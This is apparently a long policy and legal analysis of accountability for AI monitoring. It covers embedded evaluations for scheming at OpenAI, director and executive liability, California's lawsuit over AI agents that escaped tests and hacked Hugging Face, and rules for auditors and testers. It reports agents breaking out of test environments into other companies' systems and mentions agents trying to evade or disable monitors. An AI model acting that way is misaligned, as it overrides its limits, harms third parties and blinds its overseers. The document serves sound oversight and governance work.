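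Outside testing can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents where its models went beyond a test's intended boundaries. Some tests of hacking ability deliberately lower a model's safeguards, so a mistake in an evaluator's set-up can be dangerous. This is a good argument for making assessors run their experiments on the company's premises and equipment, as Transluce will.

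Once evaluators work on site, on company devices and after a security check, confidentiality is a stronger reason to limit what they take away or publish than to limit what they read. OpenAI could let an assessor search Slack for messages about a particular monitor without letting anyone copy them. It could exclude personnel and legal channels and record every search. This would take staff time, and someone would have to decide which channels to exclude, but it would give evaluators much more evidence than approved interviews alone.

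Staff time is also a constraint. Each assessor needs engineers to explain systems and find data, and some of those engineers would otherwise be repairing the monitors. Four assessors with unlimited requests could be quite disruptive, so an agreed scope is sensible. A fairer scope would reserve part of each assessor's time, perhaps a fifth, for questions the assessor chooses after arriving.

### Visits with an end date

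OpenAI's pilots are all time-limited reviews carried out inside the company, not continuing monitoring. Transluce has six weeks, which would fit the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels, judging by length alone. Apollo's work is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, and METR's to one training run.

Six weeks is a short time to observe a company. If major models come out roughly every 110 days, a 42-day visit has about a 38% chance of including a release. It would also be slightly shorter than the 46 days over which the Hugging Face attack developed. Past transcripts help a good deal, since evaluators can read about events they missed, but the transcripts can't show how staff respond to an alert today.

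Regular reviews would be a cheaper alternative to embedding evaluators permanently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a review of whole companies instead of single models. METR designed the review to be repeated periodically, whether or not a model was about to be released. Participating companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. They also approved which non-public facts METR could publish, so repeating reviews doesn't by itself solve the problem of disclosure. But it would let an evaluator check whether a company had fixed the faults found in an earlier review.

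How much even a short review can establish depends on whether its access survives the first few weeks. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research set out four claims it thinks a developer must be able to make with confidence, and the OpenAI pilot follows them closely. Each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, code and rewards |
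| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The models themselves, and time to design new tests |
| Models never attempted subversion in internal use | Logs of internal use and the monitors' alerts |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | The models' raw reasoning, and seeded tests of the monitors |

By 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work. Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, said OpenAI saw the job as only "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes. In November, OpenAI had described wider work that included monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and several models.

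If Meinke is right and the limits stay, Apollo could answer for part of the first claim and almost none of the third. Researchers at Nightingale think Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such evaluations "may not amount to much" without the necessary access, resources and influence on decisions. Apollo can still publish an account of what OpenAI withheld, which would show the safety committee which records to ask for.

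## When companies and directors answer for monitoring they delegated

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's records. The company's safety committee had hired good monitoring staff, read their reports and paid for independent tests. At a rival company the committee did almost nothing, but no agent happened to escape. If we judge overseers by results, the careful committee failed and the idle one succeeded, but those verdicts are reversed if we judge the quality of their oversight.

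Overseers can be accountable for what happens, even if they did their job well (*outcome accountability*), or only for how well they did their job (*process accountability*).

One argument for judging overseers by outcomes is that outsiders can usually see the results. This approach also leaves overseers free to choose their methods and gives them a reason to fix problems that no rule covers. But outcomes depend partly on luck, which a committee can't control, so others argue for judging the process, including the questions the committee asks. Regulators and shareholders can also judge a process before anything goes wrong, which matters a lot if the first bad outcome could be irreversible.

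### The problem of many hands

Outcome accountability requires deciding who is responsible for an outcome. When many officials contribute to a government decision, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this *the problem of many hands* in a 1980 article.

Thompson rejected two common solutions. Blaming whoever is at the top is simple, but that person may have had little control over what happened. Blaming the whole organisation spreads the responsibility so widely that nobody in particular has to change anything. He preferred to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, and ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known.

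By this standard, the committee in the earlier example of the dismissed password alert could defend itself by saying that its summary left out the alert, but only if it had made a reasonable effort to get better information. In a 2014 article, Thompson put more emphasis on responsibility for how an organisation is designed. This emphasis suits AI monitoring well because so much depends on choices people make in advance, such as which workloads to monitor.

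### What a breach reveals about the overseers

Even if everyone agrees that a breach was the committee's to prevent, it may be weak evidence that the committee was careless. Suppose a careful committee has a 2% chance of a serious breach in any year, and a careless one has a 6% chance. If outsiders begin 80% confident that a committee is careful, then after a breach their confidence should fall to:

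0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06) = 57%

The committee is still more likely than not to have been careful. A year without a breach is even less informative and raises their confidence in the committee only to 81%.

The economist Bengt Holmström studied how to reward hidden effort in *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979). In his model, an owner pays a worker whose effort the owner can't see. The owner should make pay depend on any further evidence that reveals something about effort beyond what the result already reveals. Suppose 90% of careful committees commission seeded tests of their monitors, but only 20% of careless ones do. If outsiders learn about the tests as well as the breach, they can tell the two kinds of committee apart much better:

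| What outsiders learn | Chance that the committee was careful |
|---|---|
| There was a breach | 57% |
| There was a breach, and the committee had commissioned tests | 86% |
| There was a breach, and it had not | 14% |

This partly answers the objection that outcome accountability punishes bad luck. Suppose careful oversight takes a committee one unit of effort and lowers the chance of a breach by four percentage points. A penalty for any breach must then be at least 25 units to make the effort worthwhile. With that penalty, a careful committee would expect to lose 0.5 units a year through bad luck alone. If the penalty applies only to a breach without tests, it can be about 22 units, and a careful committee would expect to lose only about 0.04 units a year.

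Some bad luck still gets punished, and in Holmström's model this is deliberate. The owner already expects the worker to make the effort, and cuts pay after a bad result only to preserve the incentive to work hard. But directors who face large penalties for bad luck will want more pay or insurance, and good candidates may refuse to serve.

Process accountability can reward paperwork. Once careless committees learn that a test report protects them, they may commission easy tests to have one on file. If 80% of careless committees in the same example do so, a committee that has a test report when a breach occurs has a 60% chance of having been careful, barely higher than the 57% outsiders could calculate without the report. Evidence about process is useful only if it's much easier for careful overseers to produce than for careless ones.

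Honest paperwork can also go out of date, as an auditor's findings can. Erpenbach points out in *Board Oversight of AI* that a system can keep its approval and its place on the risk register after people start using it for something else, and recommends that boards periodically check whether it still has the role they approved.

### How people respond to being judged

Overseers may also think differently depending on what they expect others to judge. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments on accountability and concluded that it makes people think more carefully and self-critically only under fairly specific conditions. People must learn that they will have to explain themselves before they form an opinion. Their audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, care about accuracy, and be more interested in how people reached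 their judgement than in a particular result. The audience's views must also be unknown, because otherwise people tend to say what it wants to hear.

In some of these experiments, people who expected others to judge only their results became more defensive and kept putting money into failing projects. A safety committee that has approved a risky release could react to early signs of trouble in a similar way.

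A later experiment by Welton Chang, Tetlock and colleagues (2017) gives some support to the other side. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their accuracy, their methods or both. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge with others. Those who answered for both kept some of each advantage.

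Forecasters get frequent results to learn from, but a safety committee may go years without a serious breach. Seeded tests can give the committee more frequent results. Shareholders or a regulator could then apply outcome accountability without waiting for a disaster, by judging the committee partly on whether the monitors' detection rate had improved.

### When Delaware lets directors rely on reports

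The same choice arises in corporate law. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, strongly favors judging directors by their process.

Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. They can also rely on an outside expert if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. A safety committee is therefore usually protected when it relies on a report from the head of monitoring, even if the report turns out to be wrong.

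The protection covers only what directors actually relied on, so they can't defend ignoring internal evaluations by citing a report on public products. Directors also lose the protection if they know a report is unreliable. The section covers only directors, so officers can't use it to defend their own conduct.

The section applies less clearly to an AI system's summary of alerts. Such a summary might count as a company record, but software is not an officer, employee or expert. Directors could rely on the summary more safely if a named person checked it and presented it as their own report.

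### From Caremark to McDonald's

Delaware courts developed a separate duty of oversight through shareholder lawsuits. These are usually *derivative* suits, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

*Caremark* (1996) concerned a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors to refer patients. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. Shareholders argued that the directors should have prevented this. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim was weak and approved a settlement that changed how the board supervised compliance but required no payment from the directors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting problems to them, and that only a sustained or systematic failure to do so would make them liable.

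The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million after employees failed to report suspicious transactions connected with a fraud. The court set out two ways for directors to breach their duty:

- They utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls.
- They set up a system but consciously fail to oversee it, so that they don't learn of problems that need their attention.

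In both situations, directors are liable only if they know that they are failing in their duty. AmSouth's directors had a compliance department and received regular reports, so the court upheld the dismissal of the case. The employees' failure was not enough to make the directors liable.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker that sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died. Managers had received several worrying reports about hygiene, but the company's reporting system stopped below the board. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to tell it about serious problems. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. It rejected the argument that complying with food regulations at the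 factories amounted to oversight by the board. The case later settled for $60 million.

The Court of Chancery took a similar view of Boeing in 2021. According to the shareholders, no board committee was directly responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had no regular way to hear employees' safety complaints. Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn held that the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX did not show that the board had its own safety reporting system. She also allowed a claim that the directors had ignored a warning by treating the first crash largely as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

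The 2023 decision on McDonald's extended the duty to officers. Shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must set up reporting in their own areas and address warning signs or report them upward. He refused to dismiss the claim against Fairhurst but weeks later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warnings with new training and policies.

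This decision matters for AI companies because most information about monitoring goes no further than executives. A head of safety who receives a serious warning and deliberately keeps it from the board could be in breach even if the directors are not.

### Why directors rarely lose

The courts in *Marchand* and *Boeing* decided only that shareholders had alleged enough to continue. Neither case reached a trial. Allen called the oversight claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win, and shareholders still face several obstacles:

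- They must show bad faith. Most large companies' charters already protect directors from paying damages for carelessness.
- The board normally decides whether the company sues. To take over that decision, shareholders must give detailed reasons to doubt that at least half of the directors could judge the matter impartially.
- They have to find those details before the stage at which a court can order the other side to hand over evidence. They can ask to inspect company records, but changes to Delaware law in 2025 mostly limited this to formal documents such as minutes and board papers.
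- Courts are much more willing to allow claims about breaking the law than claims about business risks that turned out badly.

The last obstacle protected the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers used in 2020 to reach its customers. The committee responsible for cybersecurity had not reported on it to the full board for more than two years. The Court of Chancery thought this was poor oversight but dismissed the shareholders' case in 2022 because the directors had not knowingly let the company break the law and the facts did not suggest bad faith.

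Even when a claim succeeds, directors rarely pay much themselves. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006) searched for cases in which outside directors of US public companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets in any kind of shareholder suit, and found 13 in 25 years. Companies and insurers usually pay, though a lawsuit can still damage a director's reputation and take a lot of time.

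This leniency has a sensible reason. If directors were personally liable for every failure below them, they could reject worthwhile risks for fear of one mistake. But an AI failure may mainly harm people outside the company, who have no say in how much risk the directors take.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim based on AI risk by May 2026. The cases on food and aircraft are therefore the best guide, though a rough one.

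### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the company's charter. A director can therefore support an expensive pause for safety without showing that it will eventually make shareholders richer.

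The public has no right to sue directors for striking a bad balance. Shareholders can sue only if they together hold at least 2% of the company's shares, or a smaller stake in some listed companies. At the largest AI developers, 2% is worth billions of dollars. Directors also satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it.

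The ordinary duty of oversight also applies, and claims under it are not subject to the 2% rule. Public benefit status may even help shareholders who bring these claims, because a company whose stated purpose is to develop AI safely would have trouble arguing that safety was not mission critical.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which has no shareholders, so a state attorney general would normally enforce the duties of the foundation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California have negotiated terms for the committee, so they should know fairly well what it promised to do.

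### A committee that saw only summaries

Suppose an AI company's board has a safety committee that meets four times a year. Before each meeting, the head of monitoring sends it a four-page report on the number of alerts, how quickly staff closed them and a few trends. AI agents then escape from a cybersecurity evaluation that the monitors didn't cover and damage another company's systems. Regulators fine the AI company, and its shareholders sue the committee's members.

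If nobody had warned the committee, the shareholders would probably lose, because the committee had a reporting system and used it. Section 141(e) would protect the members' reliance on the summaries if they believed the head of monitoring was competent and honest. The shareholders could argue that four pages were too little for such a dangerous product, but that sounds like carelessness, and they would have to prove bad faith.

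Now suppose the company's internal auditor had warned the committee by letter in May that the monitors didn't cover cybersecurity evaluations. The minutes for June and September don't mention the letter. The members can no longer say they relied in good faith on summaries of the monitoring, because they knew what the summaries left out. A court could infer from the minutes that they had consciously ignored the warning.

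The shareholders would still want to connect the failure to a breach of law. California's SB 53 might help them, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If the company had promised in its framework to monitor all dangerous evaluations, the May letter would have warned the committee of a legal violation as well as a technical gap.

Small changes to the facts would alter the likely result:

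| What happened to the warning | Likely result for the directors |
|---|---|
| Nobody gave one | Dismissal |
| The committee ordered a repair, and managers falsely reported that they had finished it | Probably dismissal, unless the members had reason to doubt the managers |
| The committee did nothing | A good chance that the claim can proceed |
| It reached the head of safety, who deliberately withheld it | Probably dismissal for the directors, but possible liability for the head of safety |

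These rules give directors a reason to read only summaries, because a director who finds a warning in the raw records has to act on it and has more to explain later. The duty to set up a reporting system should counteract this, but directors can satisfy it with a fairly minimal one. A committee that wants to know what the monitors miss has to do more than Delaware law requires.

### California's suit against OpenAI

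A company can be liable for a monitoring failure even if its directors are not. It is generally liable for what its employees do at work, and courts often treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge. If an engineer sees agents breaking out of a test and the news never reaches the board, the directors can argue in their defence that they did not know, even where the company cannot.

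On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The complaint names no director or executive, but it includes 100 placeholders for defendants the state may add later. By contrast, Florida's attorney general, who sued in June over alleged harms from ChatGPT, seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what the complaint calls reckless and wilful conduct. The Florida suit has ten counts, including negligence, and seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

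One of California's two claims is under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company instead broke its own internal policies, ran tests without adequate monitoring on models it knew to be dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

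This claim seems the easier one to prove, at least where it concerns misleading statements, because the state can compare what OpenAI published with what it did without showing which employee or committee was at fault. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

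The other claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of such testing. OpenAI could reply that most of these people have suffered no harm and that Hugging Face can sue for its own losses. But California's courts have applied nuisance law broadly. In 2017, an appeals court upheld much of a judgment that made paint companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous. This precedent may explain why the state so strongly emphasizes what OpenAI knew.

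The state wants court orders to stop the alleged conduct and abate the nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unfairly, give up profits from the conduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 or so losses of control as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would be only $400,000. The court could instead count each misleading communication, as California courts did in a case about pelvic implants, where they imposed $302 million in penalties on Johnson & Johnson.

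A court order may matter more than the money. Myrow (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, sees two possible benefits. A judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring, and the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. That evidence might show who at OpenAI knew about the earlier warnings, but much of it may never become public if the parties settle early.

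OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. METR has testified to Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). But a shared technical problem is a weak defence to the claim about misleading statements, because each company chooses what it tells the public.

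On 12 November, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI and its competitors Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs have a harder task than the attorney general under the Unfair Competition Law, because they must show that they themselves lost money or property. *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) reported that another non-profit sued OpenAI over the attack in September.

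The state and OpenAI also disagree about how well the company cooperated with the investigation before the lawsuit. California alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow, the company says it briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI may well have briefed the office several times without handing over the documents the state wanted.

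No court has yet ruled on either claim, according to IBTimes UK. Even a complete victory for California would not establish whether OpenAI's directors had neglected their duties. A judge could find the monitoring inadequate, and Delaware law could still protect a committee that relied on reassuring reports.

### Making an executive sign

Personal certification gives one executive a duty to find out whether the reports are true. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign each annual and quarterly report. Among other things, they certify that:

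- as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission
- they are responsible for the controls that bring important information to them
- they have recently evaluated whether those controls work
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses, and about any fraud by managers

An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report faces up to ten years in prison, or 20 if the act is wilful.

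The promise about controls is the most useful one for AI monitoring. Without it, an executive could avoid learning about problems and still truthfully sign a statement limited to what they knew. The FTC's 2019 order against Facebook applied the same method to privacy. It required Mark Zuckerberg to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme complied with the order, and false certification could lead to civil or criminal penalties.

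Even with certification, it is still hard to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the head of the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried under the certification rules. Several of his former finance chiefs admitted to fraud, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

British bank regulators can penalise a senior manager who didn't take reasonable steps, without proving that the manager lied. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system run by a supplier, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. It found that he had not made sure TSB properly supervised the supplier, and had accepted, without enough checking, the supplier's assurance that it was ready. An AI executive who accepts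 a monitoring team's assurances could be in a similar position.

A certificate for AI monitoring could combine the two approaches. Every quarter, an executive outside research and product development would sign a statement to the safety committee that includes:

- every category of work that used agents, and whether monitors covered it
- the latest detection rates from seeded tests, and who ran the tests
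- each known gap, with the person responsible for closing it and a deadline
- any attempt by an agent to evade or disable a monitor

The executive would answer for taking reasonable steps to make the statement accurate, rather than for every escape. A regulator or the board would need the power to impose a penalty, because a signature without consequences would not make the executive accountable.

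Executives who have to sign such statements often ask the managers below them to sign similar ones. This can reveal problems, because a manager may hesitate to sign a claim they were happy to make in a meeting. It can also recreate the problem of many hands, with 40 managers each vouching for a small part and the executive relying on their signatures. The executive should therefore have to list which claims they checked directly, and how.

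## How third-party auditors are held to account

An executive who signs for a company's monitoring may rely on an outside auditor's report, and so may customers, insurers and regulators. Suppose an auditor carelessly tests an old version of the company's model and reports that the monitors catch at least 85% of misconduct by its AI agents. The monitors catch only 40% of misconduct by the new version, and an agent escapes and causes $50 million of damage.

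The company still answers for the escape. There are four main ways to make the auditor answer for the report:

| Means | Who can use it | What they have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The client, here the AI company | The auditor broke its agreement, and this cost the client money |
| Liability to outsiders | People who relied on the report, and sometimes people who were physically hurt | The auditor owed them a duty of care, was careless, and caused their loss |
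| Licensing and inspection | A regulator or professional body | The auditor broke a rule or a professional standard, usually whether or not anyone lost money |
| Reputation | Anyone who hires auditors or reads their reports | Nothing in court, but they have to find out about the failure |

### Contract and reputation

Contracts protect the public rather poorly because a client may be happy with a lenient audit. The AI company in the example could sue its auditor if its managers didn't know about the old version. If they did know, the auditor could argue that a company shouldn't recover money for a deception it took part in. New York's highest court upheld a strong form of this defence in *Kirschner v. KPMG* (2010).

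Audit contracts often limit damages, for example to the size of the fee. Some clients also promise to pay if an outsider sues the auditor. That promise is attractive to a small AI evaluator that can't afford a lawsuit, but it removes one of the evaluator's reasons to be careful. The SEC has long held that a financial auditor isn't independent if its client has agreed to cover losses from the auditor's negligence.

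Losing its reputation can be a much harsher penalty for an auditor than a lawsuit. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, lost almost all its clients in 2002 after Enron, whose accounts it had audited, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the firm's criminal conviction in 2005, too late to save it. But the risk to its reputation hadn't made Andersen strict enough with Enron, which had paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of that for work other than auditing.

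The people who would punish a bad AI auditor often can't see its mistakes, because the developer can usually redact the report and years may pass before an incident exposes an error. The developer also chooses the auditor, so a lenient auditor might keep its clients even if it loses the respect of researchers.

### Outsiders who relied on the report

Courts have been deciding for nearly a century which outsiders can sue a careless auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent and its books contained more than $700,000 of invented sales. Ultramares, which had lent the importer money, sued the accountants.

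Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo of the New York Court of Appeals held that the accountants owed Ultramares no duty of care, because one careless slip could then expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He allowed a new trial for fraud. Auditors commit fraud if they certify something without genuinely believing it, and extreme carelessness can be evidence that they lacked that belief. Even under this narrow rule, an AI auditor who signed a detection rate without running any tests would risk liability for fraud.

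The British House of Lords reached a similar result in *Caparo v. Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in an electronics company, Fidelity, and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that the company had lost more than £400,000. The judges held that an outsider can sue only if the loss was foreseeable, the relationship with the auditor was close enough, and it is fair to impose a duty. Fidelity's auditors did not owe Caparo that duty, because the law requires audits so that shareholders as a group can supervise the company's managers, not so that investors can decide what to buy.

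Many American states are more generous to outsiders. They follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law from 1977. To win a claim for *negligent misrepresentation* under this rule, an outsider has to show that:

- the auditor supplied false information in the course of its business and didn't take reasonable care over it
- the auditor knew that the information was meant for this person, or for a limited group that includes them
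- the person relied on it, with good reason, in a transaction the auditor meant to influence or one much like it
- the person lost money as a result

In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that third parties can sue an auditor for negligent misrepresentation only if they belong to a limited group that the report was meant to influence. If an AI auditor knew that its client would use the report to sell agents to a particular hospital chain, the chain could probably sue, but a small business that found the same report online probably couldn't.

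Under a broader rule in Section 552, people with a public duty to give information can be liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. Once governments require AI audits, an injured customer might use this rule to argue that an auditor who writes a report under a safety law owes the public a duty of care. The auditor would reply that the law puts the duty to publish on the developer, and it isn't obvious who would win.

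### People who never read the report

The most likely victims of an escaped agent are bystanders, such as a company whose servers it attacks. They haven't relied on any audit, so they can't win a claim against the auditor for negligent misrepresentation.

Under another American rule, section 324A of the same *Restatement*, someone who takes on a service that protects other people can be liable if they perform it carelessly and someone is physically harmed. It can be enough that the client, rather than the victim, relied on the service. If a developer stopped running its own checks because the auditor had approved the monitors, a person injured by an agent might have a claim against the auditor.

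The word "physically" excludes most of the harm from the incidents of 2026. The rule covers injuries and damaged property, but stolen credentials and the cost of rebuilding servers are mainly financial losses. An auditor is therefore more exposed to liability if its client's agents control hospital equipment than if they write code.

Certifiers of ordinary products have faced claims like these. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* magazine's seal of approval. The magazine's publisher had no part in making or selling the shoes, but a California appeals court let her sue it because it had encouraged shoppers to rely on its judgement.

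### The PIP breast implants

The best-known case against a safety certifier took more than a decade, and different courts reached different conclusions. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. By the time French inspectors discovered this in 2010, several hundred thousand women around the world had received PIP implants.

EU law required an approved outside body to examine PIP's quality system before PIP could sell the implants. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and did not find the industrial silicone.

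Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, had her implants removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the EU Court of Justice what the rules required, and in February 2017 the court held that:

- A certifier has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records.
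- If there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, the certifier must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations.
- The certifier's work is meant to protect patients, but national law decides when patients can claim damages from it.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim a few months later.

French courts took longer and disagreed with each other. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, in a case involving more than 1,600 women. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent, in a ruling that affected about 2,700 women. Arguments over compensation continued afterward.

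French law makes it easier to reach such a result. Anyone who suffers a loss through another person's fault can generally claim compensation, so the women didn't have to show the special relationship that *Caparo* requires. PIP had deceived TÜV Rheinland, as TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout. The dispute was over how thoroughly a certifier must check when the manufacturer is lying.

If a rule like the one in the 2017 ruling applied to AI, an auditor would have to investigate if it compared a developer's computing records with its monitoring logs and found thousands of hours of agent activity that no monitor read. But if the auditor never asked for the computing records, it might have no warning sign and therefore no duty to investigate. Auditors would then have an incentive not to look too closely, as directors do under Delaware law.

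Legislators can remove this incentive by specifying which checks auditors must make. The EU's 2017 medical device rules require certifiers to carry out a routine audit every year and at least one unannounced visit every five years. The new AI audit laws don't specify checks in this much detail.

### When the test itself does the damage

Besides writing careless reports, outside testers can cause harm themselves. Tests involving Irregular, a contractor that examines the security of AI models, were among those that led to incidents in 2026. Such incidents leave the developer and the tester to settle who was at fault.

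Suppose a developer lends a tester a model with its safeguards lowered. The tester builds what it believes is an isolated environment but leaves an internet connection open, and the model gets into a real company's systems. The tester made the immediate mistake, but the developer knew more about what the model could do and could have monitored the session itself or refused to lend the model until someone had checked the environment.

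Under American law, a company that hires an independent contractor usually isn't liable for the contractor's carelessness, so a developer usually isn't liable for an outside tester's. There are exceptions if the company chose an incompetent contractor, or if the work is dangerous without special precautions. Testing whether a model can hack seems a good candidate for the second exception, although courts have had little chance to consider it. The developer can also be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it failed to warn the tester that the model had escaped from similar environments before.

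The two companies can agree in their contract that one will reimburse the other. That settles who pays in the end, but it doesn't stop the victim from suing both.

A better contract would also specify, before the test begins, who isolates the environment, who confirms that it is isolated, who watches the model, who can stop it, and who tells anyone affected. A sensible default would be the American rule for clinical trials, under which any duty not transferred in writing stays with the sponsor. The developer would then be responsible for any duty the contract omits.

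The tester in this example is acting as a supplier and shouldn't later audit the same programme, because it would be judging precautions it had designed.

### What the new laws require

Illinois became the first American state to require audits of advanced AI companies when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that California and New York law contain no equivalent requirement.

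The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The auditor examines whether the developer has published the safety framework the law requires and is following it. How much there is to audit therefore depends on how much the developer has promised in its framework. For example, if the developer has promised to monitor all its agents, the auditor has to examine that monitoring.

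The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid it from taking notes or making copies. In its report, the auditor must describe any important failures to comply, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain its method and evidence. The lead auditor must sign the report.

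Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must explain its redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full version until five years after it stops offering the model. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can ask for the report, but the law lets the developer redact their copy too. Officials may therefore have to judge an audit without seeing the most sensitive findings.

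Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law bans developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it contains no similar ban or penalty for auditors. Members of the public can't sue under it, so they have to rely on any rights they have under other laws, including rules like section 552.

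California regulated AI auditors without requiring audits. It enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone who sells or carries out a "covered" AI audit from 2029 to be registered with the state. An audit is covered if it assesses controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows the framework it published under SB 53 would probably count, but pure research into a model's abilities probably wouldn't.

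Registered auditors have to keep their evidence for ten years and follow rules on independence:

- They can't audit a company if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement.
- They can't audit systems or controls that they designed or ran.
- They can't assign anyone who worked on the subject of the audit for the client in the previous 12 months.
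- Individuals can't discuss a job with the client during the audit.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. Without that ban, an auditor can sign a favourable report and start negotiating a job with the client days later.

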